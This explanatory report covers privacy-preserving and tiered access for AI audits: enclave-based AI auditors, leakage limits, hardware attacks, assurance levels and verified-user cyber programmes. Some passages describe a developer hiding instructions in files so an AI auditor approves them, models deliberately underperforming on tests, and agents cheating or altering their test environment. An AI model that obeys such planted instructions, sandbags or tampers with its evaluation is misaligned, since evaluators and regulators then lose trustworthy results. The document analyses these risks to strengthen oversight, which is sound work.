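Some checks a regulator might want are hard to write as a fixed program, such as whether a developer's private code contains the misuse filter the developer advertises. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes putting an AI auditor inside the enclave to read the code. The regulator's software sends the auditor questions, and a filter blocks every reply except "true", "false", "unsure" and "error". The developer has to supply a hash of every file before the audit starts, so it can't change a file partway through.

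Rowstron tested this on the code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the public code as though it were private. When asked whether each codebase implemented its paper, the system answered yes for 18, partly for two and no for one, whose source files turned out to be empty skeletons. Rowstron then paired each codebase with the wrong paper, and the system correctly answered no all 21 times. During an audit of Rowstron's own project, the system found that the code didn't yet include the limit on questions described in the draft paper.

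The auditor was less reliable on matters of judgement. Three other questions concerned only the code: whether it was complete and tested, whether it was of production quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. When Rowstron repeated the audits with the wrong papers, 18 of the 63 answers to these questions changed (29%), although the code was the same. A regulator could therefore rely on such an auditor to spot a missing feature, but should repeat any question with a borderline answer.

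The experiment tested the auditor's judgement but not the hardware, because Rowstron simulated the enclave. The auditor sent what it read to a Gemini model on Google's servers, so a real audit of secret material would need a capable model inside the enclave. An owner could also hide instructions in its files that tell the auditor to approve them. The signed record would preserve evidence of this trick, but somebody would have to suspect it and look for it.

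### How much the answers reveal

Even a one-word answer reveals something, and a dishonest regulator could use a long series of them to extract a secret. The most that a series can reveal, measured in bits, is

information revealed ≤ number of questions × log₂(number of possible answers)

With four possible answers per question and a limit of 40 questions, an audit can reveal at most 80 bits, or about ten characters of ordinary text, which is far too little to copy a model. Rowstron's audits of the 21 codebases took between 23 and 54 questions each, so the longest could have revealed up to 108 bits.

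However, a limit in bits doesn't account for how dangerous the revealed information is. Ten characters are enough for the name of a virus, and 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one item from a list of a million. The owner also has to apply the limit across all audits, because ten sessions of 40 questions could reveal 800 bits in total.

Test scores leak information in the same way. A 300-question test has 301 possible scores, so each run reveals at most about 8 bits. Suppose a developer trains two versions of a model, one with extra papers on a particular family of viruses, and runs both through the secret test. If the version with the extra papers does better, the developer learns that the questions probably cover those viruses. The evaluator can prevent this by keeping the score to itself, since PySyft lets the two sides choose who receives the result. If the developer has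 to know the result, the evaluator can report only whether the model passed and limit how many versions it will test.

The time an answer takes can also reveal information about how it was produced. Rowstron suggests releasing every answer after the same delay, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this into the prototype.

### If the hardware fails

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to defeat enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that infer secrets from side effects of the computation, interrupt a running enclave or exploit the way it uses memory. Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws. The signed report includes software versions, so an evaluator can refuse to use an outdated machine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* points out that the evidence also depends on the quality of the list of approved software, which somebody has to keep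 up to date.

A fix can't recover questions or model weights that a thief has already copied. If the chip's signing secrets leak, someone could also forge a report for a test that never took place.

Running the test on chips from several manufacturers would make the score harder to forge, because an attacker would have to break all of them. But it would make the secrets easier to steal, because breaking any one would be enough. Evaluators should therefore use several kinds of chip when they mainly need a trustworthy score and the questions are public, and only one kind when the questions are hazardous.

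*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger design for AI chips. A sealed case would wipe the chip's secrets if anyone tampered with it, and the security processor inside would have an open design that rival governments could inspect. The paper lists several unsolved technical problems. Until such hardware exists, evaluators who use an enclave for hazardous questions should also guard the room it is in.

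### Scores without transcripts

In Attestable Audits, only one combined result leaves the enclave, and a low score can have several causes. A score of 30 out of 100 could mean that the model answered everything and got 70 questions wrong. It could also mean that the model refused 65 questions and got 30 of the other 35 right, in which case the score greatly understates its ability. Formatting errors lowered the score in the prototype's own MMLU test. The compressed model scored 51.4% overall but 57.4% on the replies that the marking software could read, so about one reply in ten was in the wrong format.

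Evaluators usually find such problems by reading what the model wrote. UK AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps them follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI (since renamed), has advised evaluators to search actively for cheating by agents. Evaluators can do neither if the enclave erases the transcripts.

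Deliberate underperformance is the hardest cause to detect. Petrie and colleagues say that making tests robust against models trained to do badly on them is a very difficult open problem. The hardware could in principle check that no such training took place, but they think this would also be very difficult without exposing the developer's secrets.

The simplest remedy is to let the evaluator read the replies, as AVERI did. The evaluator already knows the questions, and the developer still sees neither the questions nor the replies. But the replies may contain hazardous information that the evaluator then has to guard, and a developer that can't see them can't dispute an unfair mark. A small group of vetted reviewers, acceptable to both sides, could read a random sample on a secure computer and settle disputes.

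If nobody may read the replies, the program could still release other totals, such as the number of refusals, the number of unreadable answers and the score on harmless questions of similar difficulty. A model that does well on ordinary virology but fails every hazardous question would deserve a closer look.

An automated reviewer inside the enclave could read every transcript. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a related system, in which a second model monitors and rewords the main model's output. The monitor comes from a different company than the models it supervises, to avoid bias. Rewording could also remove information hidden in the phrasing of an answer. But Rowstron's results suggest that an AI reviewer would be better at counting refusals than at judging whether a model was trying its best, so human reviewers should still check a sample.

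Someone has to watch the agent during a cyber test, and an enclave makes this harder. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help, because the enclave would stop if a model altered its own test environment. Catching such a change would require repeated checks, since the chip hashes software as it loads and a later change might not affect the hash. An evaluator would also need a monitor inside the enclave that can stop the run.

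### Whether this works for the largest models

The Gemini pilot used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips for its weights alone. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that Nvidia's protected mode didn't yet work across several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues still described large protected clusters as the next milestone. The organisers of the 2024 trial had warned that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster might reveal a model's secrets.

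Spot checks would avoid the memory limit. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AFTune, a system in which the developer runs the model on ordinary hardware and commits to its intermediate results. The customer then picks random pieces of the calculation for an enclave to repeat. Each piece covers only a few of the model's layers, so the enclave never has to hold the whole model. This can catch a developer that secretly uses a different model, but it doesn't protect hazardous questions, because the developer's ordinary hardware still processes them.

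The human work these tests require may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay the tests more than the hardware does. NCC Group (2025), a security company, spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, a Google system that protects users' data while a model processes it. The review excluded the underlying enclave platform. An evaluator with a week of access before a release couldn't repeat such an inspection for every test, so developers would need to have their software inspected well in advance and change it rarely.

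More government testers may soon try the method. ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* reports a research agreement to use PySyft. NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards. A more demanding trial would test an unreleased frontier model with real hazardous questions, on a cloud that the developer doesn't own.

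## Granting auditors and verified users access in tiers

An evaluator who tests a model inside protected hardware still needs the developer's permission to run it. That permission may cover anything from typing questions into a chat window to changing the model's internal workings. An access tier is a level of access to a model or information, granted according to who asks and why. Developers use tiers for outside auditors and for customers who want help that a model normally refuses to give.

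### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) uses "structured access" to mean letting people use an AI system without giving them the system itself. The developer usually keeps the model on its own servers. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what, while modification controls stop people from altering or copying it to escape those limits.

Publishing part of a model is a poor substitute for tiered access. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT gave offensive replies, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Anyone who found replacement code online could run the full chatbot, but nobody else could use it. A developer that keeps control of its model can allow some uses, refuse others, and withdraw access later.

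The main objection to tiered access is that it makes the developer a gatekeeper with a commercial interest. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies can set the rules, but this answers the objection only if they actually do. He also doubts that open release spreads power evenly, because people who download a model gain the freedom to use it but no say in how others use it. Some tools mostly help people already in charge, since an employee can't turn workplace surveillance software on the boss. This argument is persuasive for surveillance, but less so for software that finds security flaws, which a small hospital needs as much as a large bank.

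### Why auditors ask for more than a chat window

Most outside auditors have had black-box access, which lets them send a model questions and read its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can reveal a fault but can't show that a model has none, because nobody can try every question. Suppose a model gives a workable answer to a dangerous question once in 1,000 attempts. An auditor who asks 500 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it. An auditor with access to log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to choose each possible next token, could calculate the chance of a particular answer directly.

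White-box access lets an auditor see and change the model's internals. The auditor can then calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt are most likely to defeat the safeguards. Retraining the model on a few examples can show whether it still contains information that it normally refuses to provide.

Casper and colleagues consider a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. Transcripts can show only that it didn't do so in the conversations the auditor tried. If the auditor couldn't tell conservative users from liberal ones by looking at the model's internal signals, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats them alike. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to training data, documents and the company's own test results.

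*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, the same method works on any model, and black-box access carries fewer risks than deeper access. Setting this minimum still leaves room to ask for deeper access when the stakes are high.

Auditors can get deeper access to a model without receiving its weights. They can send an analysis program to the developer's servers and receive only the results. Some results could still help someone reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues want a way to settle disputes over particular requests. Auditors can also work at the developer's offices, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's employees may be more likely than auditors to take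 know-how to competitors, because rival companies regularly try to hire them.

### What each level reveals and exposes

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. They describe four depths of model access:

| Model access | What an auditor can do | What it exposes |
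|---|---|---|
| None before release | Test the public version with its safeguards on | Very little, but the public may meet a danger first |
| Black-box | Question several versions, including ones with weakened safeguards, and read their chains of thought | Dangerous answers from the weakened versions |
| Grey-box | Also read log-probabilities and some internal signals, and retrain the model on chosen data | Clues to the model's size and design, and ways around its filters |
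| White-box | Also see and change all internal signals, and inspect the filters directly | Possibly enough to rebuild parts of the model |

These levels indicate the risk of theft better than the risk of misuse. A criminal who wants an attack plan has little use for a model's internal signals, but could get the plan from a black-box version with no safeguards. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use such a version for a cyberattack. Developers should decide separately how deeply an auditor may inspect a model and whether its safeguards are on.

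Information about the model also ranges from minimal to comprehensive. For training data, a developer might list the topics it excluded, state what proportion of the material has dangerous uses, or let the auditor search the datasets. An auditor who knows that the developer removed some virology papers can test whether the removal worked. Details of safety filters are especially useful to attackers, because exact thresholds and successful attack prompts show how to get past the filters.

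In one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only obvious problems, using tests they already have. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Deeper access can make each test more informative, but using it usually takes more time.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but doesn't spell out what access to the model should include. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to fill this gap:

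- **AL1:** black-box access and minimal information, which they consider the least a signatory can offer.
- **AL2:** grey-box access and substantial information, for models with significantly greater abilities.
- **AL3:** white-box access and comprehensive information, for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result.

They think companies could offer AL2 now, since developers have already given outsiders most of its parts at some point. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence for AL3 comes mainly from open models. The levels are their own interpretation of the code, and regulators may disagree with it.

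### Four levels of assurance

A thorough audit of one model can still miss a danger elsewhere in the company. An audit of OpenAI's public products, for example, would not have covered the unreleased research model that led the Hugging Face attack. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computers and how it makes decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit:

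| Level | What it requires | What it could still miss | Rough cost | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed models, deliberate deception | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Several months; grey-box access, training logs, incident records and staff interviews | Problems outside the areas sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
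| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access, continuous monitoring and the right to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks of hardware and tamper-evident records, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

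Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels depended on large investments beginning soon. They intend AAL-4 for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

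The target date for AAL-2 has passed, but SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 and the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident each lasted only about a week. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain if companies bought more audits. Their warning about the lower levels goes against that interest, since customers learn from it that AAL-1 auditors take most of a company's statements on trust.

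### Who should grant access

An auditor chosen by the developer may worry that a critical report will end the relationship. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must not depend on the findings, that lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the company they audit, and that audit firms should not rely heavily on one client. Other industries often treat it as a warning sign when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but staying below that level could be hard with so few frontier developers. The developer can protect its secrets by keeping the model on its own servers, but an auditor who works for several companies may still carry ideas between them, even by accident.

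Government institutes don't depend on audit fees, and some have staff who can handle classified information. The US nuclear agency's work with Anthropic would have been difficult for a private auditor. However, governments have their own interests. Washington asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's AISI, which showed that one government can delay another's safety tests. Public institutes can also run dangerous tests, as AISI's July incident shows.

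The voluntary US framework for testing models before release is especially hard to judge because the White House didn't publish it. Outsiders can't tell what access the agencies expect, how long they may take or who sees the results. They also can't check whether the agencies treat every company alike. Anyone can read the European code, but its central requirement is vague. The US government could publish its procedure while keeping the test questions and any dangerous findings secret.

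An independent body could choose the auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues propose one modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It would set standards for auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those who did it badly. If developers paid into a common fund, the body could also assign and pay auditors, so that no company could dismiss an auditor for criticising it.

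This would deal with the conflict of interest best, but a single body holding every developer's secrets would be an attractive target and have great power over the industry. It would be safer for the body to assign auditors without storing models or test questions. Developers would keep their models, and governments would run the tests that need classified knowledge.

### Stronger models for verified users

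Security specialists often need the same attack code as criminals, because the surest way to check whether a flaw is serious is to exploit it. A filter that blocks criminals therefore blocks specialists too. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now called Daybreak, relaxes such filters for people and organisations it has approved.

The programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for common defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a repair works. Daybreak Red is for more sensitive work, and includes models trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login check:

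| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

These figures measure willingness more than skill. On a separate test of finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it sometimes wrote shorter reports. But for the riskiest requests, Red access provides nearly all the extra help, so a stolen Red account would be worth much more to an attacker than a stolen Blue one.

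OpenAI's rules reflect this difference. It keeps the standard safeguards on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for Blue users. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although a few have Red as an exception. Organisations with Red need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers.

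OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. That last criterion probably favours large organisations over a capable person working alone. In September 2026, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported thousands of users across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. OpenAI also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, such as water utilities and local governments. The announcement omits how many applicants OpenAI rejected and how many approved users broke the rules, which would help outsiders judge whether the checks work.

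OpenAI also decides which foreign governments to help. In September 2026, it offered Ukraine access to defend its civilian infrastructure against Russian cyberattacks. Protecting hospitals and power supplies is a good use of the programme, but a private company chose which side in a war got its tools. Critics of structured access worry about this kind of power even when a company uses it well.

### Identity checks and the people they exclude

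Individual applicants have to prove who they are. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI asks for a government ID, runs the kind of identity checks that banks use, and looks at signals such as the security of the applicant's device. An outside company, Persona, handles the verification. Individual users also need a physical security key to log in, which makes it much harder to take over an account with a stolen password.

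Anthropic also uses Persona, and says that Persona collects and holds the user's ID and selfie while Anthropic decides how they are used and how long Persona keeps them. Persona likewise tells users that the retention period depends on the organisation that requested the check and on legal requirements. OpenAI's help pages for Daybreak don't give a retention period for identity documents. Applicants should be able to see the retention period before they upload a passport.

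These checks exclude some legitimate users. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and doesn't approve anyone under 18. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes an applicant who passed Persona's check but was still refused, with no way to take the case further. One complaint can't show how common this is. OpenAI has also admitted removing some Blue users because of its own technical error, and it told them to reapply without guaranteeing approval.

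The contract may put off others, and a small charity might reasonably decide not to sign it. It lets OpenAI make most customers cover the cost of third-party claims if someone misuses their approved access, and the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply.

OpenAI could reduce mistaken refusals by telling applicants which requirement they failed and letting a person review the decision. It could do this without revealing how it detects fake documents. Regional limits are harder to fix because OpenAI may be unable to verify people in some countries, and some of those excluded will be defending hospitals or charities.

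### When a list of experts becomes a target

An attacker can use a register of approved users to find out whose accounts can produce working attacks. A hostile government may also use it to choose whom to bribe or threaten. A hardware key protects the login, but it doesn't help if the user gives in to that pressure or if an attacker already controls the user's computer.

The companies that check identities can make mistakes too. Gioino (2026) reported in February that researchers had found nearly 2,500 files belonging to Persona, one such company, open to anyone on the internet. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* describes code for 269 checks, along with software that compared faces with watchlists. Persona replied that the site contained no customer data. The incident still shows that a specialist in sensitive data can leave files exposed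 by accident, though it doesn't show that anyone's passport leaked.

Companies can limit the damage from a break-in by storing less in one place. The identity checker could confirm that an applicant passed, then delete the ID and selfie unless the law requires it to keep them. The AI company would keep the approval and its expiry date, but no copy of the ID. A thief would then need to break into both companies to link an account to an identity document. This protection is weaker if many AI companies use the same checker, because one break-in there could expose people who applied to any of them.

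The conversations of approved users need protection as well. A water company that uses Daybreak to find flaws in its systems may describe weaknesses it hasn't yet repaired. OpenAI doesn't automatically exempt these users from data retention, and it has good reason to monitor models with reduced safeguards. But attackers who stole the stored conversations could learn about those weaknesses, so OpenAI should delete technical details as soon as it no longer needs them for safety checks.

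### Access for three auditors

Suppose an independent body assigns three auditors to a chatbot company. One tests the model's knowledge of biology, another checks whether its monitoring is biased, and the third reviews its referrals to police. Their access could look like this:

| Auditor | Access | What the company logs | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Grey-box access to a version with its filters off, on the company's servers | Times, accounts and number of requests | After 20 business days |
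| Bias in monitoring | Noisy totals of mistaken flags for each language | Every query and the privacy budget it used | When the budget runs out, or after three months |
| Police referrals | Conversations with names removed, on an offline computer at the company | Every file opened, when and by whom | After 10 business days |

The company has good reason to monitor anyone using a weakened model, but if it kept a full log, it would see the biology auditor's secret questions. It therefore records only activity, such as the number of requests. If an account that normally sends 300 requests a day suddenly sends 5,000, the company can suspend it without reading any of them. The auditor keeps the full transcripts and shows a random sample to a vetted reviewer. Protected hardware could also keep the questions hidden from the company.

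The bias auditor can start with error counts for each language, without reading any conversations. Suppose the filter wrongly flagged 1,000 of a million harmless English speakers (0.1%) and 300 of 100,000 harmless Arabic speakers (0.3%). Differentially private noise at ε = 1 would typically change each count by only one or two people, so the threefold difference would still be obvious. However, the company's reviewers decided which flags were mistakes. If they share the filter's bias, the counts will miss part of the problem, so independent Arabic speakers should recheck a sample of their decisions.

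The referrals auditor doesn't need access to the model but has to read some of the company's most private material. Charnock and colleagues designed their access levels for tests of dangerous abilities, so the levels don't cover users' conversations. Removing names protects users only partly, because a threat against a former partner may still identify both people. The auditor therefore works on site and can't copy files.

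If the company made 200 referrals in a quarter, reading them all at 30 minutes each would take 100 hours. The auditor should also read 300 randomly chosen cases that the company's reviewers decided not to refer, since an attacker they missed won't appear among the referrals. At ten minutes each, these would take another 50 hours, so two people could finish everything in ten working days. If 1% of all the dismissed cases should have been referred, the sample would probably include at least one of them. The auditor also needs someone to call immediately if they find a threat that still looks imminent.

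Each login should expire automatically, and an auditor who needs more time should have to apply again. The biology transcripts remain hazardous after the login expires, so they need their own deletion date. The auditor should keep them until the company has had a fair chance to dispute the score, and then destroy them.
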